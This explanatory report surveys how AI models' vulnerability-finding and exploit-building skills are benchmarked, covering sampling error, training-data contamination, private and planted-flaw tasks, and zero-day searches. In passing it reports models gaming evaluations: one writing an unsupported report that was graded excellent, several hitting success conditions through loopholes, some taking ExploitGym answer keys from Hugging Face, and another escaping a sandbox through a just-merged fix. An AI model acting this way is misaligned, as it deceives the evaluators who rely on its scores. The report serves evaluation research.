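For a four-point gap to exceed sampling error, *s* would have to be below 14 points, so the two models would need similar scores on nearly every case, which they probably don't have. If one model explains the flaw and the other misses it in one case in ten, they score 90 points apart on those cases. If each model does better on half of those cases and they tie on all the others, *s* is about 28 points and any gap under about eight points is within sampling error. A single such case moves the gap by almost two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 15-point deficit to the leader is harder to attribute to chance.

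The judge also makes errors. N-Day-Bench publishes its transcripts, and a commenter on the forum Hacker News reported a case in which neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 found the file named in its instructions. GPT-5.4 gave up after nine steps, and the judge recorded a miss. Claude Opus 4.6 used all 24 steps, then wrote a vulnerability report anyway, which the judge graded "excellent". The commenter suspected that the model had drawn on similar code or flaws in its training data. It may also have guessed well from the hint. The commenter suggested having the judge examine every step of the search as well as the final report.

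Another commenter found that GLM-5.1 had reported that a program lacked a check while quoting the lines that perform it. The report scored 93. The marking scheme may contribute to such results, because evidence quality counts for only 10% and the judge sets the overall score instead of calculating it from the parts.

In the first hours of the discussion, mufeedvh answered a different criticism, that the benchmark contained no flawless code and so could not measure false alarms. The reply was that the next run would include a false-alarm rate. The complaints about the judge went unanswered, as did a question about whether the models could search the internet. Internet access matters because every case has a public advisory by the time of the test, and a date filter does not stop an agent from looking it up.

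### Smart contracts robbed in 2026

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold or pay out money under fixed rules, so a flaw in one can let a thief empty it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent has to find the flaw and steal the money in a local simulation. Its score is the value of what it takes, so the evaluators don't need a judge to decide whether a written explanation is convincing.

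The original test already separated newer contracts from the rest. Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, according to CryptoRank, and TodayOnChain reports 19 successes on the 34 newer ones, or 56%. The success rate evidently didn't collapse when the models couldn't rely on memory, although 34 contracts is a small sample and both figures pool several models. The newer contracts yielded far less money, $4.6 million or roughly $240,000 per exploited contract, compared with $550.1 million or about $2.7 million each for the full set, but dollar totals depend heavily on how much money the victims had.

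In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues published an update with 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model they tested. Each model had eight attempts per contract, and only the best counted. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated funds, valued at the exchange rates on the days of the real thefts. The next-best model took about $15 million less. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit the truebit contract, and no other model exploited the makina contract. Cheng's team also estimated that the revenue of its newest models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before.

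A model with a true success rate of 74% would get twelve successes out of twelve about one time in forty, so the usual 95% interval extends down to 74%. Allowing eight attempts also helps a model considerably, since one that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts on a contract will succeed at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. With so few contracts, one or two large ones can account for most of a $15 million lead, which makes the doubling time a fragile estimate. The finding that Mythos Preview can exploit contracts it has never read about is much better supported, because even a few successes would establish it.

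### Building an exploit for a flaw the model may know

Two larger benchmarks don't filter flaws by date. They measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, so they use older, repaired flaws and give the model a description of each one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that creates a new flag for every run, covers 898 flaws.

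| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Software | V8 | Ordinary programs (520 flaws), V8 (185), Linux kernel (193) |
| What the model receives | A description and the fix | A description and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Limit per attempt | 300 turns | Two hours |
| What counts | 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code | Running unauthorised code through the intended flaw |
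| Standard defences | On | Off in the main test |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Final step on 18 of 41 flaws | 157 of 898 |
| GPT-5.5 | Final step on none, or one with OpenAI's own agent software | 120 of 898 |

ExploitBench checks some of the steps by running the same input on the faulty and the repaired program. Its graded scale also shows where weaker models stop. Nearly every model reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, but only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got past V8's internal barrier, and GPT-5.5 did so on just two flaws. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, and no other model except Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more than 15. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

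Prior knowledge distorts these scores less than it would in a test of discovery. The evaluator gives every model a description of the flaw, so a model gains little from remembering the advisory. Complete exploits are also much rarer than advisories. Wang and colleagues have no reference exploit for many of their tasks, and they note that this scarcity makes contamination less of a concern.

One of their cases involves a V8 flaw reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a five-line input that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program. In 71 minutes, GPT-5.4 found another way to reach the flaw and built a working exploit from it. GPT-5.4 can't have remembered the exploit from a write-up of the flaw, though the exploit stopped working once the researchers turned the defences back on.

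A model's memory of its training data matters most for flaws with a complete published exploit. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw, even if the flaw already has a fix, and write-ups exist for flaws in ExploitBench. Some of ExploitGym's kernel flaws come from a similar Google programme, whose entries each include an exploit and an explanation of how it works. The kernel scores (22 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Mythos Preview) cover both these flaws and others taken from automated bug reports.

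Both teams tried to avoid counting copied exploits. ExploitGym blocks access to most of the internet, and a judge model is supposed to reject any run that reproduces a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human reviewers on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the reviewers on all 58 and the other on 56. But the reviewers labelled only whether each exploit used the intended flaw, so the comparison doesn't show how well a judge recognises a copied exploit.

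ExploitBench instructs the model to assume it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and to ignore whatever it thinks it knows, but an instruction can't erase what the model remembers. The grading is a stronger safeguard, because the program's memory layout changes between rounds and an exploit has to work in all of them. Lee and Brumley counted 429 submissions with a fixed memory address written into them, none of which earned credit for it. However, a model could still pass by remembering a well-made public exploit, because those work out the addresses as they run. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques, as a human expert would, and did not see them reproduce known attacks. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

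Their best evidence comes from a single flaw, CVE-2023-6702. The known public exploits for it worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the author of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no information about this technique was publicly available. The model therefore can't have copied it from a write-up, though it may have known about the flaw and the less reliable exploits and improved on them. Each of the other 17 successes would need a similar comparison with the public record.

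A fix is more likely to reveal the steps below a full exploit than the exploit itself. Developers often add a test to a fix to catch the flaw if it returns, and that test may itself trigger the flaw. Lee and Brumley left these tests in, so they put little weight on the lowest steps. Xiao and colleagues removed the tests from their Firefox patches.

Old software also contains other flaws that have since become public, and Wang and colleagues warn that agents may already know some of them. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 69 ExploitGym tasks without using the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. In the transcripts the researchers read, the agent had mostly come across a more useful flaw nearby. That is a real skill, but a count of captured flags doesn't show whether an agent discovered a flaw or recalled it, so ExploitGym leaves these runs out of its main score. Sometimes the other flaw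 was previously unknown. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the OpenAI model of that name, the model found and used two zero-days during an evaluation, and OpenAI disclosed both to the maintainers.

### How quickly the material runs out

Scores on a fixed set of old flaws become harder to interpret with each generation of models. Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.55 of ExploitBench's 16 steps without hints, or about 60%, according to The Decoder. By June 2026, a month after the paper, LLM Stats listed Claude Fable 5 at 78%, apparently on the same measure. The newer model may be better. But Lee and Brumley have put their code online with the transcripts from every publicly available model they tested, so later models may train on hundreds of attempts at the same 41 flaws.

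Date filtering avoids this by discarding old items, so the evaluator constantly needs new ones. Suppose 20 suitable flaws become public each month and an evaluator compares two models at the end of December. The evaluator can use 120 flaws to test a model with a cutoff at the end of June, but only 40 to test one with a cutoff at the end of October. To compare both models on the same uncontaminated flaws, the evaluator can use only those 40. The model with the latest cutoff therefore limits the sample size for the whole comparison, and the evaluator has to retest older models whenever a newer one is added.

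The alternative is to give each model its own test set. The original SCONE-bench did this, with a cutoff of June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models. This gives each model as many test items as possible, but one model may face easier flaws than another. Such differences in difficulty can also hide or imitate the effect of memory in a before-and-after comparison such as SEC-bench's. The 2026 update of SCONE-bench used a single date for all models, which left 12 contracts.

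Pooling several months of cases gives more precise scores, but only for models trained before the first of those months. To establish a ten-point difference between two models that each solve about 80% of cases, an evaluator needs roughly 120 cases if each is scored only as solved or unsolved. Collecting that many would take nearly three months at N-Day-Bench's April rate. The filter also depends on accurate training cutoffs, and the April run included Kimi K2.5, whose cutoff is uncertain.

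The shortage is worst for a developer testing a new model before release, because few vulnerabilities have been published since its training cutoff. Waiting for more would delay the decision the test is meant to inform.

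## Testing on private tasks and planted vulnerabilities

Evaluators who can't find enough recently published flaws can write private tasks, keeping the content and solutions unpublished, or plant a vulnerability in a copy of real software. Either way, the evaluators know the answer in advance and no public page contains it, so they can test a new model as soon as it is ready.

### Writing the flaw and the answer together

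Suppose an evaluator wants to test models on Larkpic, the invented picture library, after its maintainers have fixed the caption flaw. She copies the repaired code and deletes a different check, one that limits the size of thumbnails. She then creates a picture file that triggers the new flaw and writes a fix that removes it. The file must crash her copy but not the original, and her copy must still open ordinary pictures. Finally, she removes the change history because it would show the deletion. Larkpic's users never receive the altered copy, so the planted flaw endangers nobody and she doesn't need to report it to the maintainers.

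A private task can also be a program or network built only for the test. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a proprietary suite that OpenAI and Anthropic use to assess their models. Some of its tasks test one skill, while others require a chain of attacks.

Planting flaws also gives the evaluator a known total. If she plants ten and a model finds seven, it has found 70% of them. She can't calculate that percentage for real software, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws it contains.

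An evaluator has a duty to disclose when a test turns up a flaw in software that people use. Most of the code in a planted copy is Larkpic's real code, so an agent searching for the thumbnail flaw may find another that the maintainers have never noticed. Larkpic's users have that flaw too, so the evaluator should report it. She also has to investigate unexpected findings before she marks them as false alarms. The same applies to private tasks that include real programs. Irregular found the zero-days it reported in Soft Serve and QuickJS through such tasks.

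### HonestCyberEval

In *HonestCyberEval*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2025) tested models on 14 flaws that contest organisers had planted in Nginx, a widely used web server. The organisers had rewritten the change history so that it gave no clues. Each model received the files containing the flaw, the program that would pass its input to Nginx, and the type of memory error it had to cause. After a failed attempt, the model saw the output, criticised its own work and tried again, with up to 15 attempts in all. Before each task, the researchers fixed the other 13 flaws so that they wouldn't distract the model.

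| Model | Version or release date | Flaws triggered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 5 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 13 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 |

All these models are long out of date. The task was also easier than finding a flaw unaided, because the model was told which files to read and only had to trigger the error, not build an exploit.

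The organisers had published the Nginx flaws, with triggers and fixes, after the contest's semifinal in August 2024. Ristea and Mavroudis thought it highly unlikely that the models had trained on this material. That is convincing for o1-preview, which appeared a month later, but less so for models from February 2025. Still, the scores don't seem to come from memorisation, since none of the later models matched o1-preview. Ristea and Mavroudis planned to add new tasks, partly because newer models might train on the existing ones.

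### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Nginx flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final, in which seven of the original 42 teams competed for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand. They drew on old N-days but made new flaws so that models would not have seen them in training.

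In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 planted flaws, or 37% of the total (DARPA, 2024). Some reports of the final give 77% because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

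The 86% counts every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so it doesn't show how well any single system did. The rise from 37% also doesn't measure progress in AI alone, because the final used different software, included only the best teams and let them run their systems on their own cloud machines instead of in a tightly restricted environment.

Older methods could also find many of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Under laboratory conditions it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, or 76%. This figure better indicates what language models added, and Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the improvement. For 15 of those 22 flaws, however,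 the systems were shown the code change that contained the flaw, which left them far less code to search.

### Genuine flaws found in the contest

The organisers expected that systems searching real code might find genuine flaws. Before the final, DARPA (2025) announced that the planted flaws would stay out of the public code and that any zero-days would be disclosed according to the Linux Foundation's practices. In the semifinal, the systems had already found one genuine bug, in the database engine SQLite3.

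In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, every team found at least one genuine vulnerability that was not among the contest's test flaws. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, including one that maintainers had discovered and fixed in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects. A few of the test flaws were genuine too. The organisers had found them while preparing the contest or taken them from unreported results of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. An evaluator who uses such a flaw has a duty to report it from the start.

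Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), where Woeste works, chose the security firm Ada Logics to check the findings. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, and the rule was to alert a project's maintainers only after its bug had been confirmed. Several reports included a fix written by a contest system.

Some of the 27 bugs were not security problems. The Java library Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any kind of exception (an error that interrupts the program) when processing a document, so it does not treat exceptions as vulnerabilities. Other bugs had disappeared by the time the engineers tested for them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects the contest's fuzzing programs, which found the same bugs again. Releasing fuzzing programs can therefore reveal a flaw before the report arrives.

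### CAISI's partly private CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents attack web applications through known, critical vulnerabilities. The best agent in the paper exploited up to 13% of them. CAISI uses a non-public version that combines some of the public tasks with private ones.

A private task in this benchmark may use a publicly known vulnerability. The evaluator can keep the choice of flaw, the target server and the solution secret, but a flaw with a CVE has a public entry, and a model may have read about it. Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorising the benchmark, but what it already knows about the vulnerability can still affect its result.

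Keeping a task private also doesn't fix flaws in its design. An agent passes by causing a specified effect on the server, such as making it unresponsive. When CAISI reviewed logs from 15 tasks, it found that several models had caused the effect without using the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, overwhelmed one server with data. Several models found the same loopholes, which suggests that the tasks were flawed. CAISI changed its instructions so that such a run counts as a failure, and planned to adopt fixes made by the developers of the public CVE-Bench.

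### What a gap between public and private scores can reveal

A model that has seen the public tasks will do better on them than on private tasks of equal difficulty. But two sets of tasks are rarely equally hard, so the evaluator needs a reference model that cannot have seen either set. The following numbers are invented.

| Model | 200 public tasks | 200 private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, trained before the public tasks appeared | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
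| New model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The reference model's five-point gap suggests that the public tasks are slightly easier. If the new model gets the same benefit, it would score about 65% on them without prior knowledge. The remaining 15 points suggest contamination. Memorized solutions raise the score only on the 35% of tasks the model couldn't otherwise solve, so a 15-point gain would require it to have memorized 15/35, or about 43%, of the public solutions.

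That estimate is very rough. Each of the four scores has a sampling error of √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / 200), where *p* is the score. Combining them gives a margin of about 13 points on the 15-point excess, so the true excess could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. If the public score stays at 80%, the share of remembered solutions could be anywhere from about 9% (2/22) to 58% (28/48). The uncertainty is much greater on a small benchmark. With eight public and seven private tasks and a success rate near 50%, even a single model's gap between public and private scores would have to exceed about 50 points to rule out chance.

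Scores from CAISI's (2026) tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, show why the reference model matters. The tests included SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of bugs to fix, and PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Neither is a cyber test, but the same comparison works for cyber tests.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Gap |
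|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |

GPT-5.4 mini has a larger gap than DeepSeek's 30 points, so DeepSeek's gap alone is weak evidence of contamination. PortBench may separate strong models from weak ones better than SWE-Bench Verified does. Several of the models may also have seen the public bugs. These scores can't establish whether contamination caused the gaps, because the two benchmarks test different skills and none of the four models is known to be free of contamination.

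CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 looked weaker on CAISI's own benchmarks than on those DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. Contamination could contribute to that difference, but so could DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks.

### Who can see the tasks and answers

A private test remains private only if everyone with access keeps it that way.

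| Who has access | What they can see | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Task writers and partner organisations | Tasks and answers | Give each person only the tasks they work on, and record who opens them |
| The model provider | Instructions, files the agent reads, command output and the model's answers | Contract terms, or running the model elsewhere |
| The company renting out the computers | Potentially anything on the machines | Encryption, or the evaluator's own hardware |
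| The agent | Anything it can reach during the test | Keep the answer key and grading program on a separate system |

Even a government institute may share its private tasks with other organizations. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies. It also used reasoning puzzles that their owner calls "semi-private", which CAISI says means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen them.

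The model provider is the hardest party to keep a private test from. When a test runs through the provider's own service, the provider's computers receive all the text that enters or leaves the model. In *HonestCyberEval*, that text included the full vulnerable source files. The evaluator can withhold the answer key, but if the model succeeds, the provider's log still contains a working solution.

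The AI Cyber Challenge had the same problem on a larger scale. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, says the contest blocked internet access except to approved commercial models and the resources needed to build the systems. This kept outside answers away from the competitors, but they still had to send the planted code to the model providers. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports 1.9 million queries to language models in the final.

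An evaluator can ask for a contract that bars the provider from training on the logs, limits which employees may read them and sets a date for deleting them. The contract should also cover material derived from the logs, because staff could otherwise read a task, write twenty similar ones and train the next model on those instead. The evaluator will struggle to check whether the provider complies. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) warns that when training data is private, outsiders cannot know whether a model was trained on a particular test.

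Running the model outside the developer's service avoids relying on the developer's promise, but the evaluator needs the model's weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud hardware, so the tests did not have to pass through DeepSeek's service. But in a later evaluation of Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK's AISI ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

NIST keeps the datasets for some AI tests outside cybersecurity, and developers cannot access them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*. The evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, starts with models that interpret images, in fields such as genomics and public safety.

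Answer keys need stricter protection than tasks, since the agent must see the task but never needs the key. The evaluator should store the key outside the test environment and away from any service an agent might reach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had taken solutions to the ExploitGym benchmark from the hosting service Hugging Face while being tested.

### Easy or recognisable flaws

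Planted flaws can be easy to find. In the contest, an ordinary fuzzer found more than half of them. The organisers made some easy on purpose because they wanted to test repair and the sorting of duplicate reports rather than discovery. Since a high score may mean only that the flaws were easy, an evaluator can run a fuzzer first and report results separately for the flaws it misses.

Planted flaws can also look artificial. Zhang and colleagues describe three that resembled capture-the-flag puzzles. These were backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, and a system could fix them by deleting them. One of the Nginx flaws depended on an option that ordinary web servers don't have. A model that knows the original program well might notice such additions without understanding why they are dangerous, and an agent that can download the original could compare the two versions line by line.

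The amount of code can also be a clue. In the contest tasks where systems examined a code change, the changes with planted flaws had between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without had from about 3,200 to over a million. A system could have separated the two groups by length alone, though that doesn't mean any did. Mixing flawed changes with harmless ones of similar length and style would remove this clue.

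Recognising a test can also lower an agent's score. The company Contrast Security describes an experiment in which one agent coordinated several reviewers. The coordinator overrode three correct critical findings because it concluded that the flaws were intentional study material. It based this on a folder named "vulnfactory", which the experimenters had not realised the agent could see.

The best evidence that the contest measured a real skill is that all seven systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. This doesn't show that the 86% figure applies to naturally occurring flaws, because a system could be good at finding planted flaws and only occasionally find real ones. Evaluators who need to know how a model performs on naturally occurring flaws have to include such flaws in their tests.

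### Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't check a private task for mistakes or tell whether an evaluator chose tasks that favour one model. Open benchmarks benefit from this scrutiny. Hamin and Edelman recount how users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could read future fixes in the change history. Because the benchmark's logs were public, others could measure how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

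Hamin and Edelman suggest publishing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. If that would reveal too much, an evaluator can publish the test settings and explain how it checked transcripts for cheating. For tasks that are already public, Hamin and Edelman suggest that developers share solutions only on request, so web scrapers don't collect them.

For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not select the ones on which the model did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which showed that it had set the model up properly. These steps help readers judge the procedure, but readers still have to trust that the private tasks are sound.

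A second evaluator could inspect the tasks and rerun them, but this would give another organisation access to them. The first evaluator could also publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the secret task file, before testing begins. If it releases the tasks after retiring them, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint and look for mistakes that secrecy had hidden.

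## Testing by searching real software for unknown vulnerabilities

Some evaluators let models search current, widely used software for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. These searches have no answer key, unlike tests on planted flaws.

### What an unknown flaw rules out

Anthropic turned to this method in early 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview was solving most of the company's existing benchmarks. In April, Carlini and colleagues argued that a model that finds a zero-day can't be recalling it from training data, because the data can't have described a flaw that nobody knew about.

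The argument assumes that nobody has publicly described the flaw. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) defines zero-days as flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. A flaw can meet that definition even if someone else has publicly described it or a very similar one.

Suppose a photo-printing program contains a copy of Larkpic's old caption code, and its maintainers never noticed the Larkpic fix. Their program lacks the same check and nobody has reported it, so the flaw is a zero-day. A model that has read the Larkpic advisory may still recognise the mistake at once. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar with GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. According to Anthropic, the model tried fuzzing the program and analysing its code, found nothing significant, and then read the change history, where it found an earlier security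 fix. VentureBeat reports that this fix had added a missing check to the font-handling code, and that the model reasoned backwards from it to a flaw that was still there. The flaw was new, and human researchers also work this way, but the model had just read an example of the mistake. Another model might remember such an example from training, so although Carlini's argument rules out memory of the answer, it doesn't rule out memory of a strong hint.

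Mythos Preview is less likely to have found its best-known flaw, a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, through its resemblance to a known bug. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a computer remotely, but only by combining two mistakes with an arithmetic overflow that made a seemingly impossible condition true. Security researchers are familiar with each of these kinds of error, so the model probably drew on general knowledge of them, but it still had to work out how they fitted together in this program.

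Forgotten bug reports are harder to exclude. A user may have reported a crash ten years ago, and a maintainer may have closed the report as harmless. The flaw then has no CVE and the current maintainers don't know about it, but the model's training data may include a precise description of how to trigger it.

A flaw can also have a fix that nobody has announced. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. In the sandbox software's public code, the model found a fix merged 55 minutes before the test began. It inferred that the installed version probably still had the flaw, and captured the flag five hours after the merge. The fix reached users four days later, with the next release. Irregular calls this an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol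 for a very small quantity. The fix was too recent to be in the training data, and building the exploit took skill, but the developers had found the flaw before the model did.

An evaluator can't prove that no description of a flaw exists anywhere, but several checks make the label "unknown" more credible:

- Run the proof of concept on the newest development code as well as the latest release. If it works only on the release, somebody has probably fixed the flaw already.
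- Search issue trackers, mailing lists and change histories for the affected function and the symptoms, since a forgotten report won't mention a CVE. Look for similar fixes elsewhere in the project and in any program that shares its code.
- Ask the maintainers, who can see private reports.
- Compare the date of the run with the date of the fix. FreeBSD (2026), in its advisory for CVE-2026-4747, gives the time to the second for each version, such as 01:14:55 UTC on 26 March for version 14.4.
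- Read the transcript for leads from earlier fixes.

Carlini and colleagues also published hash commitments for flaws they couldn't yet describe. Those can't show that nobody else had described the flaws.

Mistakes in these checks matter most when a claim depends on one or two finds. Suppose the checks miss an earlier public description for one in five supposed zero-days. Of 22 such finds, about four or five would already have been public. If the errors are independent, there is almost no chance that all 22 were, so the evaluator can still conclude that the model finds unknown flaws.

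### The search with Mythos Preview

Carlini's team ran each agent in a container that held a program and its source code, with no internet access. They essentially asked the agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test its guess. It then either submitted a bug report with a proof of concept or concluded that there was no bug.

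The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. The team then told each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the highest rated, so that hundreds of agents wouldn't find the same bug. A final agent filtered out reports of real but unimportant bugs, and human reviewers checked the most severe of the rest.

The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because the tool AddressSanitizer can confirm them by stopping a program that misuses memory. Opus 4.6 had earlier found 112 such bugs in Firefox, all of which proved real. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that outsiders don't know how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contains, so the published examples may not be representative. This objection is weaker for memory errors than for logic flaws, such as a missing permission check, because AddressSanitizer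 can't detect logic flaws.

Anthropic compares models more systematically with an internal benchmark, regularly running them on about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. The score for a run is the severity of the worst crash it produces, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program executes next).

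| Severity | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview reached the lower two tiers on about 8.5% of entry points, compared with under 4% for Opus 4.6. Both models had one run per entry point, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. The gap at tier 5 matters more for security, because the ten results there came from ten separate, fully patched targets. The lower-tier figures count crashes and may overstate the number of distinct flaws, because two entry points can lead to the same faulty code.

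### What the OpenBSD flaw cost to find

Carlini's team ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. The team warns that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The cost of a discovery has to include the failures. If a run costs *c* and finds the flaw with probability *q*, the expected cost of finding it is

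*c* / *q*.

If a run costs $20 on average and one run in a thousand finds the flaw, the average cost per success is $20 / 0.001 = $20,000. A budget of $50 would pay for two or three average runs and give about a 1 in 400 chance of finding the flaw.

Even the $20,000 is a rough estimate, because a single success gives little information about *q*. The usual 95% interval for *q* is from about one success in 180 runs to one in 40,000, so the expected cost per success could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $790,000. The same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars, before paying people to review the reports. The average would be higher for an evaluator who also searched programs in which the model found nothing.

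### CyberGym's 34 zero-days

*CyberGym* reports an open search alongside its benchmark of known flaws. In the search, agents looked for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both long out of date.

| Source of the finds | Crashes of the latest version | Distinct new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Open search, GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
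| Open search, GPT-5 | 56 | 22 |
| Both open searches, counting four shared flaws once | – | 25 |
| Benchmark runs on known flaws | 35 | 9 |
| Total | – | 34 |

Agents found nine of the flaws by accident. While trying to reproduce known flaws, they created 759 inputs that still crashed the program after its maintainers had fixed the known flaw. Only 35 of these inputs also crashed the latest version, and many of those had the same cause, which left nine flaws. These had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. An evaluator who had not tested the inputs on the latest version could have mistaken hundreds of old problems for new discoveries.

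The paper's introduction counts ten accidental finds, but its detailed account lists nine. Only nine fits the total of 34 flaws, which also matches the breakdown by type. Of the 34, 13 were null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an empty address, and 11 were stack overflows, which typically happen when a function calls itself too many times. Both types usually crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. Six more flaws let a program read memory outside the proper area, and only one let it write there. A count of zero-days therefore omits the differences in severity that Anthropic's tiers record.

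GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 found 18 flaws that GPT-4.1 missed, and missed three that GPT-4.1 found. If the models were equally good and each flaw were an independent trial, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 comparisons. But GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, so the result reflects its reasoning effort as well as its ability.

GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known flaws. *CyberGym* treats this agreement as a sign that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are too few to show that, since two unrelated tests would rank them in the same order half the time.

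### Why a count of discoveries is not a score

An open search has no known total of flaws from which to calculate a percentage. Ecologists face a similar problem with animal populations, which they estimate by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Applied to the two open searches in *CyberGym*, the method gives

7 × 22 / 4 ≈ 39 flaws.

This estimate is almost certainly too low. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both models are likely to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The benchmark runs had already raised the known total to 34. Mythos Preview's 595 lower-tier crashes, also in software from OSS-Fuzz, suggest that far more flaws remained.

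One way round this is to collect zero-days first and test models on them. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) combined undisclosed flaws with public and planted ones to make a list of 110 in 15 web applications. This let them calculate that GPT-5.5, the best performer, solved 16.1% of the tasks unaided and 33.0% with hints. The list was incomplete, because the models also found other flaws, including a zero-day in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

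Luck also has a large effect on how many flaws a model finds. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 95 flaws that an AI system built by their company, AISLE, had discovered in eight projects. They gave ten small, cheap models the files that contained the flaws and ran each model four times under identical conditions. On average, a single run found 68% of the flaws that the model found across all four. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws in four runs, while one run from each of four different models would find 68 flaws on average. An evaluator who pays for more runs, or combines several models, will therefore report more discoveries even if no model has improved.

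These flaws were public by the time of the study, so some models' training data may have included them. The benchmark also consists entirely of flaws that an AI system had found, and the models were told which files to examine. The percentages are therefore probably much higher than they would be in an open search. The variation between identical runs is more informative, because being told the right files should, if anything, make a search more consistent.

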